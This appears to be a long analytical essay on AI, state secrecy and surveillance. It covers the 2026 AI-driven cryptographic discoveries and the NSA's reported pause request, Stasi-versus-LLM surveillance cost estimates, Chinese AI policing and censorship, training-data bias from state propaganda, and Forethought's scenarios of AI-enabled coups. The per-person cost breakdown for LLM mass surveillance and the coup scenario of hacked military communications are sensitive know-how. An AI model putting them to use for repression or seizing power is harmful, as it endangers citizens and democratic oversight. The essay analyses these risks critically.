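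A nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group, which included the NSA's general counsel, then tried to find terms that both sides could accept. It considered requiring researchers to submit every paper to the NSA before publication, but rejected this partly because its members, who had no security clearances, could not tell how much secrecy the country needed. The group instead proposed that authors voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. By 1982 the NSA had read about 46 papers and found a security problem in two, which it settled with the authors.

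Those numbers are only weak evidence that openness was doing little damage, because someone with a dangerous paper could choose not to send it in. The NSA feared that a "blockbuster" paper would be published without review, and that the danger would grow as private companies hired more cryptographers. Davida, the only dissenter in the group, feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory. The arrangement was workable only because the field was tiny. Wallerstein counted a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and fewer than 100 papers a year.

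Agencies could also stay ahead by weakening other people's codes. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, and rigged many of its products so that they could read customers' messages. The Washington Post and two European broadcasters revealed the full story in 2020, two years after the CIA sold off what remained of the company. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the constants in an official standard for generating random numbers could have built in a way to predict its output, though they could not prove that anyone had. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 indicated that the NSA had put a weakness into that standard.

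These operations depended on deceiving customers rather than on better mathematics. An agency that could break every good cipher would have had less need to buy a cipher company, although sabotage may have been cheaper. These operations also make the public's mistaken suspicion of DES look more reasonable. People who suspected a trap door were wrong about DES in the 1970s but right about the random-number standard, and the NSA gave them no explanation in either case.

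Suspicion of the NSA was already habitual by August 2015, when the agency announced that it would move to codes designed to resist quantum computers, which could in theory break RSA. In *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* (2015), the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes examined what the agency might know, including whether it had found a way to break elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main family of public-key codes, but they had no way to find out.

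### The weaknesses of 2026

In 2026 the people with unpublished discoveries in cryptography worked for AI companies. The first public sign of how useful AI had become in the field was a pair of factoring records. In 1991 a company founded by the inventors of RSA published a list of challenge numbers, each the product of two primes, so that people could measure progress in attacking the system. Six academics set a record in 2020 by factoring an 829-bit number. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026) reports that the record was broken twice in September 2026. On 3 September Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the help of the company's coding agent, Devin. On 19 September Stephen Weis of the American company Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

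The agents used known mathematics. They adapted open-source software to run on graphics processors, the chips that AI companies own in huge numbers, and used machines that would otherwise have been idle. The main change was that one engineer with an AI agent could now do the programming that had once needed a team of specialists. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of these chips could now break 1024-bit keys. Most websites moved to longer keys years ago.

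On 30 November, Anthropic followed this with four papers by an internal Claude model on lattice cryptography, which is based on problems about grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Many of the codes meant to survive quantum computers use lattices. One paper described a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three supported the security of some lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack does not break the two main American lattice standards, though it expected the attack to improve. Three days later, NIST, the agency that sets those standards, said it remained confident in them. Because Anthropic had published the proofs in a form that a computer can check, outsiders could examine the full result when debating its consequences.

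VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the government and the leading AI companies had been discussing encryption in private since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. They had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could if they used enough compute. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

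The public heard about this in pieces. On 30 November, The Information reported that OpenAI had held back from work that might break encryption. On 2 December, the NSA advised operators of US national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that "Frontier SI companies" had told the government about discoveries affecting some systems in current use. (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the term the NSA and two other federal offices used for AI in a joint statement on the subject.) Officials saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to *Tech giants urge encryption upgrades after NSA warning* (Eddy, 2026), but nine technology companies joined the call for a faster switch. British officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery existed.

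People had to guess what it was. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had received a briefing and could not give the details. He advised people to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, which includes most public-key encryption on the internet. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, fell sharply.

The New York Times then reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for the pause. On 6 December, Reuters cited two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all stopped AI-powered research on cryptography at the NSA's request (republished by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). One of them said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The story also said that Google's work had nearly stopped in November, which *NSA AI cryptography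 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) notes had not been reported before. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied.

The Reuters sources also described rules that the NSA was considering. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, companies would limit their customers' ability to look for flaws in codes, and the NSA would see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The rules would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried to control the use and export of strong encryption and eventually gave up.

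On 8 December the NSA disputed accounts that it had requested a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published the same day, noted that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The agency could truthfully deny slowing AI in general and still have asked three companies to limit this research. Several news organisations independently reported the request, so the NSA probably did make it, but its terms remain unclear.

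### What the companies disclosed

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the companies, the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They said they had also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and begun strengthening the safeguards that stop models from helping with new attacks, but they did not mention a pause.

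Reviery's *What OpenAI and Anthropic’s cryptography statement says, and doesn’t* (2026) goes through the statement sentence by sentence, separating what readers can check from what they must take on trust. It finds that the statement names the discoverers but reveals almost nothing about the discoveries. Outsiders can confirm that the lattice papers exist and that the NSA issued a warning, but without the mathematics they cannot confirm that the new standards are safe from the same weaknesses or that there is no immediate threat.

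The companies had planned to move their systems to post-quantum codes over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027, with critical systems done sooner. The change is expensive and unlikely to be just for show, so it suggests they did not fully trust their own reassurance.

They also said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of their discoveries. Withholding the methods protects people who have yet to switch, but without the dates nobody can calculate the access lag, even roughly, as historians later did for GCHQ. The public is still better off than in 1974, when nobody outside IBM and the government knew that differential cryptanalysis existed. Anyone who runs a server in 2026 knows there is a problem and has been told how to avoid it.

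### Should research slow down?

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argued against slowing down in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She accepted that researchers should disclose dangerous results carefully, but she thought nobody could assume such discoveries would stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would mostly hold back the people trying to repair the damage. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement, which is a little odd if they had stopped work at the NSA's request.

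Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, made the same point more bluntly to Reuters: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." He expected foreign companies to do the research that Americans could not. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones by some estimates. If both figures are right, the pause has used up about two thirds of the lead. But the 90-day estimate is for the models' general ability, and a Chinese company would still have to choose this problem and devote the compute to it.

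Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and thought the government was right to decide who sees what, and when. VandeHei also thought the government's approach was sensible. The best argument for a pause is that nobody can steal a method that hasn't been fully developed, and that every month of delay lets more banks and hospitals change their encryption. The pause only has to last until most of them have done so.

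Whether that works depends on how soon somebody else finds the same weaknesses. In the older cases, independent rediscovery took 2 to 16 years, which would be ample time. The joint statement suggests a much shorter interval, because two rival companies made their discoveries separately, both "in recent months". They may not have found exactly the same weaknesses, but while testing similar models they both soon found flaws in a part of mathematics that human cryptographers had studied for decades. That favours Goldwasser's view of how discoveries spread, though it also gives people a reason to change their codes quickly, as the NSA recommended.

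### When companies tell the agency

In the 1970s the NSA apparently knew what IBM had found before IBM told it, but in 2026 the companies seem to have told the agency something it didn't know. VandeHei writes that their progress "spooked" the NSA. The agency's own timetable also suggests that it was surprised. In 2022 it gave America's national security systems until the 2030s to stop using the old codes, which would have been a relaxed schedule if it already knew they were weak. This evidence is not conclusive, because an agency that had been secretly reading foreign messages through such a weakness might also avoid any sudden move that revealed it, and would look just as alarmed when somebody else found it.

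If the NSA did learn of the weaknesses from the companies, private firms now lead the state in at least one part of cryptography, a field where it had led for decades. The public has not gained much from the change so far, because the firms agreed with the agency on what to keep secret, as IBM had. IBM's customers already had a cipher that resisted the attack they knew nothing about, whereas today's users are protected only after they replace their codes.

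The proposed rules would also make it mandatory to tell the NSA about important discoveries first, giving it a lead over the public on every one, whoever made it. The agency's jobs of protecting American communications and reading foreign ones conflict here, since a flaw that endangers American banks may also let it read a foreign government's messages. It used its knowledge to strengthen the tables in DES, but it also pressed for the short key.

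Such rules might be easier to enforce now than in 1980. The study group had to persuade a few dozen academics who worked for different universities and wanted to publish. In 2026, three American companies appear to hold most of the important unpublished work. The NSA could contact all three quickly, and it also examines some of their unreleased models. But the companies' staff are harder to sort by nationality because they include foreign experts all over the world. One of the Reuters sources said that some cryptographers who are not American could lose the right to read their own work if it were classified.

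## How much can a state see of its citizens, and how much can it understand?

Breaking a code gives an agency the text of a message, but somebody still has to read it. A police force that records a million phone calls learns nothing from the ones nobody plays back. It may also misunderstand the calls it hears, because people who think the police are listening choose their words carefully. A state can use AI to go through as many messages and calls as it can pay to process, but it is much less clear that the state can learn what frightened people think this way.

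### One minute a day

The Stasi, the secret police of communist East Germany, employed 91,000 people full-time in 1989, when the country's population was 16.4 million (Jedlitschka, *The Lives of Others*, 2012). That is one employee for every 180 people, while the KGB had one for every 595 people in the Soviet Union.

The Stasi also had about 189,000 unofficial informants, according to an estimate by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs that replaced an older figure of 174,000 (DW, *Citizen Spies*, 2008). The Stasi-Mediathek, an official online collection, assigns 173,000 of them to domestic departments. Many did little informing. The Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive, says in its reader on the Stasi that some 30,000 provided flats, telephones or letterboxes for secret contacts. Fewer than 4,000 worked directly among people the Stasi regarded as enemies.

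These figures allow a rough estimate of how much attention each East German could have received. Suppose full-time employees worked 40 hours a week for 46 weeks a year, and half of them gathered or analysed information about citizens while the rest guarded politicians, checked passports, spied abroad or ran the organisation. The half watching citizens would have worked about 84 million hours a year. If the 143,000 domestic informants who did more than lend a flat each gave two hours a week for 50 weeks, they would have added another 14 million. Divided among 16.4 million people, the total is six hours each per year, or about one minute a day.

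The working hours and the share of staff are guesses, but better estimates would not change the result much. Even if all 91,000 employees had done nothing but watch their fellow citizens, each person would have been watched for less than two minutes a day.

The Stasi divided its time unequally. If it had spent all those hours on 100,000 people, each would have had nearly 19 hours of attention a week. It could therefore follow almost anyone closely, but only by neglecting nearly everyone else. Its central card file covered six million people, about a million of them West Germans. The files behind the cards ranged from a few pages to more than a hundred volumes.

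The Stasi's equipment could collect more than its staff could hear. In the late 1980s it could tap at most 4,000 calls at once, according to the Bundesarchiv. Running every tap day and night would have produced 96,000 hours of audio a day, enough to occupy 12,000 listeners on eight-hour shifts. The department for domestic calls had just over 1,000 employees. Letters were quicker to check. According to an internal Stasi thesis, one reader checked about 800 a day. That would allow 36 seconds per letter, including time to decipher the handwriting, and the Bundesarchiv doubts that anyone sustained that pace.

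East Germans often thought the surveillance was heavier than it was. They couldn't know when they were being monitored, and they took clicks on the telephone line as proof of a tap, usually wrongly. In one joke, a man loses his telephone for slandering the Stasi after saying on a call that it was tapped. Jedlitschka thinks this belief in an all-seeing police was crucial to the regime's power.

### Collecting more than anyone could read

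The NSA had far better machines than the Stasi but a similar shortage of people to read what it collected. *Digital age expanded the NSA's mission* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) recalls that the agency's research director, Eric Haseltine, admitted in 2004 that it had trouble with "the flood of information" and thought it could either be overwhelmed or learn to manage it.

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, began to reveal how much data the agency was collecting. This included bulk records of Americans' phone calls, with details such as who called whom and when. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, defended the collection by saying, "You need the haystack to find the needle."

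Some of his own analysts disagreed. The Intercept (2015) published about a dozen documents from Snowden's collection, many of them columns from the NSA's internal network, in which staff discussed information overload. "We are drowning in information," one analyst wrote in 2010. "And yet we know nothing. For sure." Another questioned the value of collecting more data with a parable about two traders who buy melons for a dollar each, sell them for a dollar each, and wonder whether they need a bigger truck.

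In 2011, a deputy director said he had heard that the agency's system held two petabytes of data at any time, which he compared to 20 million four-drawer filing cabinets. He expected one terabyte to arrive every second by the end of the year. If both figures were right, the system held the equivalent of about half an hour of the expected inflow, so the agency would have had to discard almost everything. The American intelligence budget for 2013 set aside $48.6 million for "Coping with Information Overload".

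A training slideshow at GCHQ, the NSA's British partner, explained why more data could make an analyst less effective. An analyst with three leads, one of them interesting, may have time to follow it up. With three hundred leads, ten of them interesting, the analyst has more to find but must check an average of thirty leads for each good one.

The documents do not prove that bulk collection was useless, since they were written mostly by mid-level staff, some of whom thought the agency was adjusting well. The evidence against the phone records programme is stronger. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a terrorist threat to the United States. Snowden pointed out the following year that the men behind recent attacks in France, Canada and Australia had already been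 under surveillance.

Unread data still gives a state power over individuals. Once an official has a name, he can search the data for what that person did before coming under suspicion. The NSA's difficulty was finding names it did not already have.

### The same country with a language model

One NSA columnist doubted that computers would solve the problem because, in his experience, more computing power had produced more material for people to think about. His doubt was reasonable when computers could search for a word or a phone number but could not read the conversation around it.

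AI systems can now do much of the work between collecting a message and understanding it. One model turns speech into text, and another translates and summarises it. A facial-recognition system converts a photograph into a list of numbers and looks for similar lists in a database of known people. Software can also link the name on a bank account to the owner of a phone and the driver of a car, even if each database spells the name differently. In its review of earlier research, *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes a dramatic fall in the money and labour that mass surveillance requires.

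Reworking the Stasi calculation shows roughly how large this fall is. In a hypothetical country of 16.4 million people, the government already has access to everyone's calls and messages. Each day, each person spends half an hour on the phone and sends or posts 1,500 written words. Models read text in small pieces called tokens, perhaps one and a half per German word. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written when it came out in October 2025. OpenAI charged 36 cents per hour of transcription that year.

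| Task, for one person each day | Assumed amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribe phone calls | 30 minutes, about 4,500 words | 18 cents |
| Read the calls and messages | 6,000 words, about 9,000 tokens | 0.9 cents |
| Write a short summary | 200 tokens | 0.1 cents |
| Total | | 19 cents |

This comes to about $69 per person per year, or $1.1 billion for the whole country. A staff the size of the Stasi's, paid $50,000 each, would cost about four times as much. People reading 250 words a minute would need 24 minutes a day for each citizen, which would take 1.3 million full-time employees, or 14 times the Stasi's staff.

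Transcription accounts for nearly all of the cost. Reading and summarising would cost only $60 million a year, and using a model ten times as expensive would add about $540 million. The estimate is probably too high in one respect, because it includes transcribing every domestic call twice, once for each speaker. A government could also run open-weight models on its own hardware, perhaps for much less. It would then not depend on suppliers that might object, such as Anthropic, whose dispute with the Pentagon was partly about surveillance of Americans.

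The estimate leaves out the cost of collecting and storing the data and of paying officers to act on it. It also leaves out conversations in kitchens and pubs, which the Stasi considered important enough to send informants to hear. Even so, the labour needed to watch people closely, which once protected most of them, is no longer a serious obstacle for a rich state with access to their communications.

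The government would then have 16.4 million summaries a day, too many for officials to read, so the model would also have to select the important ones. Someone would still have to act on them. Bullock and colleagues mention a tax department whose fraud-detection system correctly identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department was slow to act because it had no clear process for following up.

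### Cameras and protests in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) measures how facial recognition affects politics in China. It compares 9,267 reports of protests, public demands and threats from 2014 to 2020 with government purchasing records from 2013 to 2019, which include 28,023 contracts between public security bodies and facial-recognition companies. One contract in Heilongjiang province required a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

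Local police bought more of this technology and more high-resolution cameras in the three months after unrest. In the year after a purchase, they hired fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. Police chiefs apparently believed that the systems could replace some patrol officers.

Showing that the systems reduced unrest was harder, because the places that bought the most were often the places with the most unrest. To get around this, the economists used weather such as thunder and rain, which affects whether people gather on a day when protests are already happening elsewhere. They worked out which weather tended to go with unrest, then tested whether the same weather led to less unrest in places where the police already had more AI.

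An increase of one standard deviation (a common measure of how much places differ) in past AI purchases cut the effect of protest-friendly weather by about a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. Neither did AI bought by public bodies such as banks, hospitals and schools, which makes it less likely that the result simply reflects well-run local governments.

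The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. In the simplest version of the analysis, the plausible range runs from almost no effect to a reduction of about half. The researchers counted unrest from news reports, so if well-equipped police were better at keeping protests out of the news, the technology would look more effective than it was. This problem is less worrying because the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive censors consider them. Beraja and his co-authors do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

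This result is more about control than understanding. A camera can identify a woman who attended a protest last year and discourage her from attending another, but the police may still have no idea how many of her neighbours agree with her.

### Language models join in

A language model could help a state understand its citizens by analyzing what they say to one another. The public evidence so far mostly shows that officials and their suppliers want such tools. In March 2025, TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese database of 133,000 examples for a language model to sort by political sensitivity. The examples included complaints about rural poverty and corrupt police. A month earlier, OpenAI had banned accounts whose users asked ChatGPT for help with a tool that would search Western social media for calls to protest against China and report them to the Chinese authorities.

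In China, the large platforms WeChat, Weibo and Douyin use AI to scan text, photographs and video as people post them, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The country had 1.05 billion internet users by 2023, far too many for human censors to follow. Automation lets the platforms block a post before it spreads, whereas censors used to delete it afterwards. It also means software scans nearly everything people publish, whether or not anyone in government asks for a report on it.

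Democracies are building some of the same tools. Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department planned to use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. Sania and colleagues compared six systems from design to daily use. The systems included American number-plate readers, British facial-recognition vans, a Dutch system called SlimmeCheck, Israel's Lavender, and police systems in China and Russia.

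The researchers found features that help authoritarian rule in both democracies and autocracies, though in different combinations. They had expected these features to differ greatly between the two. Governments used administrative records for policing, and staff who were supposed to check the systems' output often failed to do so. Scattered systems could be as hard to control as centralised ones, because each company or agency could leave responsibility to another. The comparison cannot show how common such failures are, because the researchers chose surveillance and policing systems with enough public documentation to study. It does suggest that an elected government offers little protection if nobody enforces the rules.

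### A hundred innocent people for every opponent

The Stasi had too few staff to read everything. A state that can read everything risks flagging far more innocent people than real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, imagine a system that is 99 per cent accurate in a country where one person in ten thousand is a real threat to the regime. In East Germany that would have meant 1,640 people. The system would catch about 1,620 of them, but it would also flag about 164,000 innocent people, roughly a hundred for each real opponent.

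Raising the threshold for suspicion makes the regime miss more of its opponents, while lowering it frightens and angers people who have done nothing. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "autocrat's calibration dilemma". They think China has swung from one error to the other, and their main example is the health code, an app that showed a green, yellow or red status during the pandemic. A red code could confine someone to their home. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned codes red to stop bank customers from travelling to a protest about their missing savings. Protests against the lockdowns spread across the country that November, and the government abandoned most of its restrictions in December.

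Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. This seems too strong. A state could use the first system only to make a list, then have a better model read everything available about the people on it. If the second check were also 99 per cent accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first system's, the list would shrink to about 1,600 innocent people and 1,600 real opponents. In practice the mistakes would overlap, since both models might wrongly flag a man who makes dark jokes about the president. But the second check should still help a good deal.

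How much a false alarm matters to a state also depends on how the state responds. Arresting 164,000 innocent people would be a disaster for most governments, but quietly opening files on them would not have troubled the Stasi, which had cards on about five million East Germans. Anastasopoulos and Lian are more convincing when they distinguish finding a known person, which AI does well, from predicting who will become dangerous. Prediction is harder partly because people change their behaviour once they know what the system looks for. They invent slang, leave their phones at home or, like the Chinese protesters of 2022, hold up blank sheets of paper.

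### What fear hides from rulers

East German workers rose against the government on 17 June 1953, and the Stasi had given the party leadership no warning. Afterwards it recruited huge numbers of informants to avoid being surprised again. The Bundesarchiv reader explains that where the state punishes disagreement, people hide their real convictions, so the state cannot get reliable information. The state's open supporters made poor spies because nobody confided in them. Yet about half of the informants belonged to the ruling party, compared with 18.5 per cent of adults.

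The economist Timur Kuran calls this hiding of real opinions "preference falsification". In a 1991 article on the East European revolutions, he imagined a society of ten people to show how preference falsification can lead to a revolt that surprises everyone. Each person will protest only when a certain share of the society already does. The first needs nobody else, the next two need 20 per cent, and the rest need 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The first person protests, but he is only 10 per cent of the society, so nobody joins him.

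Now suppose that, after a bad week, the second person is willing to protest once 10 per cent do. She joins, which raises the share to 20 per cent and brings in the third person, and that raises it to 30 per cent and brings in the fourth. By the end nine of the ten are protesting, although only one of them has changed her mind, and only slightly. A secret policeman who had checked a week earlier would have found one protester and nine quiet citizens, whether or not the protest was about to spread.

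This resembles what happened in 1989. The Stasi seems to have known the organised opposition well. In a June report, it counted about 160 opposition groups with some 2,500 active members. But by autumn hundreds of thousands of people were demonstrating, most of whom belonged to no group, and within a few months the Stasi was gone. Jedlitschka writes that the speed of events stunned its own employees.

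Ronald Wintrobe, another economist, described the same problem from the ruler's side as the "dictator's dilemma". The more a dictator represses people, the safer his position looks, but their fear also makes their praise harder to trust, so he knows less about how much support he has. He may pay his supporters generously, but that gives them another reason to flatter him.

Better surveillance partly weakens this argument, because preference falsification works only while people can keep what they think from the state. The Stasi had to send someone to listen to a conversation in a pub. A government that reads every private message could pick up complaints that people never make in public, and might notice when the second person in Kuran's example has her bad week. But once people know that the state reads their messages, they start to censor those too. Some thresholds are also unknowable,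 because a person may not know what would make her protest until it happens.

### Training a machine on frightened people

Fear can also distort the software that reads what citizens write. Such software learns from large amounts of text, so its results may be skewed by what censors and cautious writers leave out. Yang and Roberts tested this in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021) by training the same kind of software on Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia that follows the government's censorship rules, and on Chinese Wikipedia, which is uncensored and blocked in China. The software learns how closely words are related from the words that appear around them. It placed "democracy" closer to words such as "stability" when trained on Wikipedia, and closer to "chaos" when trained on Baidu Baike.

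Researchers writing for the political science site Good Authority found a similar effect in a newer language model. After they added Chinese state-scripted news to its training data, the model answered that China was a democracy. The effect was stronger when they asked in Chinese. They warned that recently added documents influence a model unusually strongly, so the experiment probably overstates the effect the same text would have in ordinary training.

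Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that repression can make a government's censorship AI less accurate. When people avoid saying what they think, their posts contain less information about what a dissident sounds like, so AI trained on those posts has less to learn from. Yang tested this with data on Chinese censorship. According to the summary in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the AI was less accurate at censoring when there had been more censorship and repression beforehand. Its accuracy fell furthest in a crisis, when people began to reveal their real opinions and the government presumably needed it most.

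Collecting more data of the same kind did little to solve the problem, and Yang has argued that better algorithms or more computing power would not be enough either. Data from freer countries did help. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts describe data flowing both ways, with censored text from autocracies able to affect models used in democracies, and uncensored text from democracies making models better at repression.

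This finding has become more important since Yang's experiment. Today's large models learn from text written all over the world, including a great deal of open criticism of governments. A security service that starts with such a model does not have to rely only on cautious people's posts to teach it to recognise dissent. The model may therefore recognise veiled complaints that a system trained only on local text would miss, though it still cannot recognise complaints that people never make.

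Dishonest officials are a separate source of error. The historian Yuval Noah Harari suggested that AI would turn dictators' habit of centralising information into an advantage. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace replied in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that dictators have trouble getting good data in the first place. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Crooked Timber, 2023), Farrell argues that officials whose careers depend on a number will manipulate it, and that machine learning cannot fix this kind of political problem.

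They thought AI could even make a ruler's delusions worse. Suppose local officials report that their province is calm because the ruler rewards officials whose provinces are calm. A model trained on those reports predicts that the province will stay calm. The forecast comes from an apparently neutral machine and matches what the ruler already believes, so he leaves the policy alone and promotes the officials. Their successors learn to report calm too, and the next version of the model is trained on their reports.

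Soviet planners made much the same mistake without computers when they paid for Uzbek cotton that didn't exist. AI would also give a ruler some ways to catch it. A model could compare the province's reports with satellite pictures, electricity use and the complaints in people's private messages, which local officials would find harder to fake all at once. Whether this exposes the mistake depends on whether the ruler is willing to hear bad news and whether the people who run the model dare to give it to him.

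An older remedy is to let people complain in public. Beraja and colleagues note that Chinese censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone, and some scholars think this helps Beijing learn what its local officials are hiding. But citizens who read the same reports also learn that other people are angry, and in Kuran's example this leads the next person to join the protests.

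## How could AI widen the gap between rulers and the public?

A government that can read everyone's messages still has to work out what to do about them. So far it has had to rely on officials, lawyers and advisers, who as a group are no cleverer than people outside government. Those who expect AI to change this give several reasons, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Counting AI workers

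Most simply, AI could give a government far more labour. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar estimate that by 2030 a single AI project might do the work of between 5 million and 50 billion people. The upper figure is about six times the world's population.

The calculation starts with hardware. Suppose the project has 100 million chips as powerful as the H100, an AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Each does about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so together they do 10²³. Nobody knows how many operations a second a computer would need to match a human brain, and the estimates run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. The number of human-equivalent copies that the project could run therefore lies between

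10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million

and

10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion.

A copy can work all 8,760 hours in a year, while the average American works about 1,800, so each copy does the work of nearly five people. That gives the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion workers, or about 500 million using a middle estimate of 10¹⁵ for the brain.

Even the bottom of the range would matter, since only about 20 million people worldwide work in research and development. The project could also run fewer copies at a higher speed. A copy that thinks around the clock at ten times human speed gets through a month of human thinking in a day. A president who woke up to a scandal could have a month's worth of legal and political preparation by the next morning.

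All of this assumes that AI will come to get as much useful thought out of each operation as the brain does. Forethought treats this as a condition and does not claim to have shown that it will happen.

The hardware, at least, looks roughly on schedule at the end of 2026. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, from the research group Epoch AI, puts Google's holdings at the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together at fewer than 4 million at the end of 2025, with Anthropic probably above 1 million. The world's capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. A company that started with 1 million at the end of 2025 and grew at that rate would have about 120 million by the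 end of 2029. That growth may not last, because new chips need factories and power stations, but the assumption of 100 million no longer seems extravagant.

It is harder to say how good the workers would be. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated that OpenAI already had enough hardware for tens of millions of "digital workers", but only on a narrow set of tasks. That set has grown a good deal since, as the cryptographic discoveries of 2026 show. But the larger figures require AI that can take over almost any job, including the parts nobody has written down.

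Treating AI workers as a population is also a problem because half a billion copies of one model have much the same knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes. A government might get the same bad foreign policy from all of them.

Most AI labour might work for the public rather than the government. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI compute, and they rent much of it to anyone who pays. But the public would use it for homework, marketing and holiday plans, and by Downs's logic, few citizens would bother to use AI to study the budget. A government could direct millions of copies of an AI at a single court case or election.

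### Advice that nobody else can get

The government's extra workers would be less of a worry if its opponents could hire equally good ones. Forethought is more concerned about exclusive access to the best models, which it says could arise in stages. Frontier models cost so much to train that only a few organisations can do it, and a government might merge those into one project for national security. Once AI can do most AI research, the leading project could improve its models much faster than its rivals and leave them far behind. Finally, the head of the project might decide that the best model was too dangerous, or too valuable, to share with the rest of the staff.

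Restricting a tool can be reasonable, as it was when Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the details of the encryption weaknesses they had found. But only a few people can then use the tool, whether or not the reason for restricting it is sound. Even a shared model would favour whoever could afford more compute.

A government could probably use such an advantage soonest in enforcing the law. Governments often have powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. Suppose a country has 10,000 charities, and a lawyer needs ten hours to check one charity's accounts and filings for breaches of the rules. Checking them all would take 100,000 hours, or a year's work for 56 lawyers, so officials look only at charities that somebody has complained about. With AI, they could check every charity in a day and then prosecute only those that had criticised the government. Each case might be legally sound.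 The charities could defend themselves by finding their own breaches first, or by showing a court how the government had chosen its targets. They would want an AI lawyer about as good as the prosecutor's to do either.

The victim of a hack may not find out in time to respond. Forethought imagines a president whose senior officials have sole use of the best hacking tools, in a country where robots have replaced many of the army's soldiers. When the legislature opposes him, he disables some of the robots and uses the rest to impose martial law. A version without robots seems more plausible in the near future. Coups often succeed because soldiers believe the plotters have already won, and a group that had broken into the army's communications could spread that belief quickly.

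Forethought therefore recommends that developers give hacking tools first to the people who defend important systems, under close supervision, but make strategic advice public wherever they can. When they can't, they should at least offer it to auditors, legislators from every party and the project's employees.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls an AI strategist a "virtual Bismarck". Otto von Bismarck was the Prussian statesman who unified Germany by 1871 through three short wars and skilful diplomacy. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" advising a government on diplomacy, war, research and the economy. It could also work out how best to combine autonomous weapons, surveillance and propaganda, three other tools that worry him. In a separate essay, he expects AI this capable if current trends continue for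 another year or two.

Amodei fears the Chinese Communist Party most, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI. Further down he includes AI companies, which he admits is awkward as the head of Anthropic. He has interests at stake, since Anthropic supplies American defence and intelligence agencies and he wants to stop chip sales to China. But his argument about citizens does not depend on which country is ahead. Even if several powers had equally good AI and none could conquer the others, he argues, each could still repress its own people, because the public would have no powerful AI of its own. The argument depends mostly on that premise, and would be weaker if the public could use models nearly as good as the government's.

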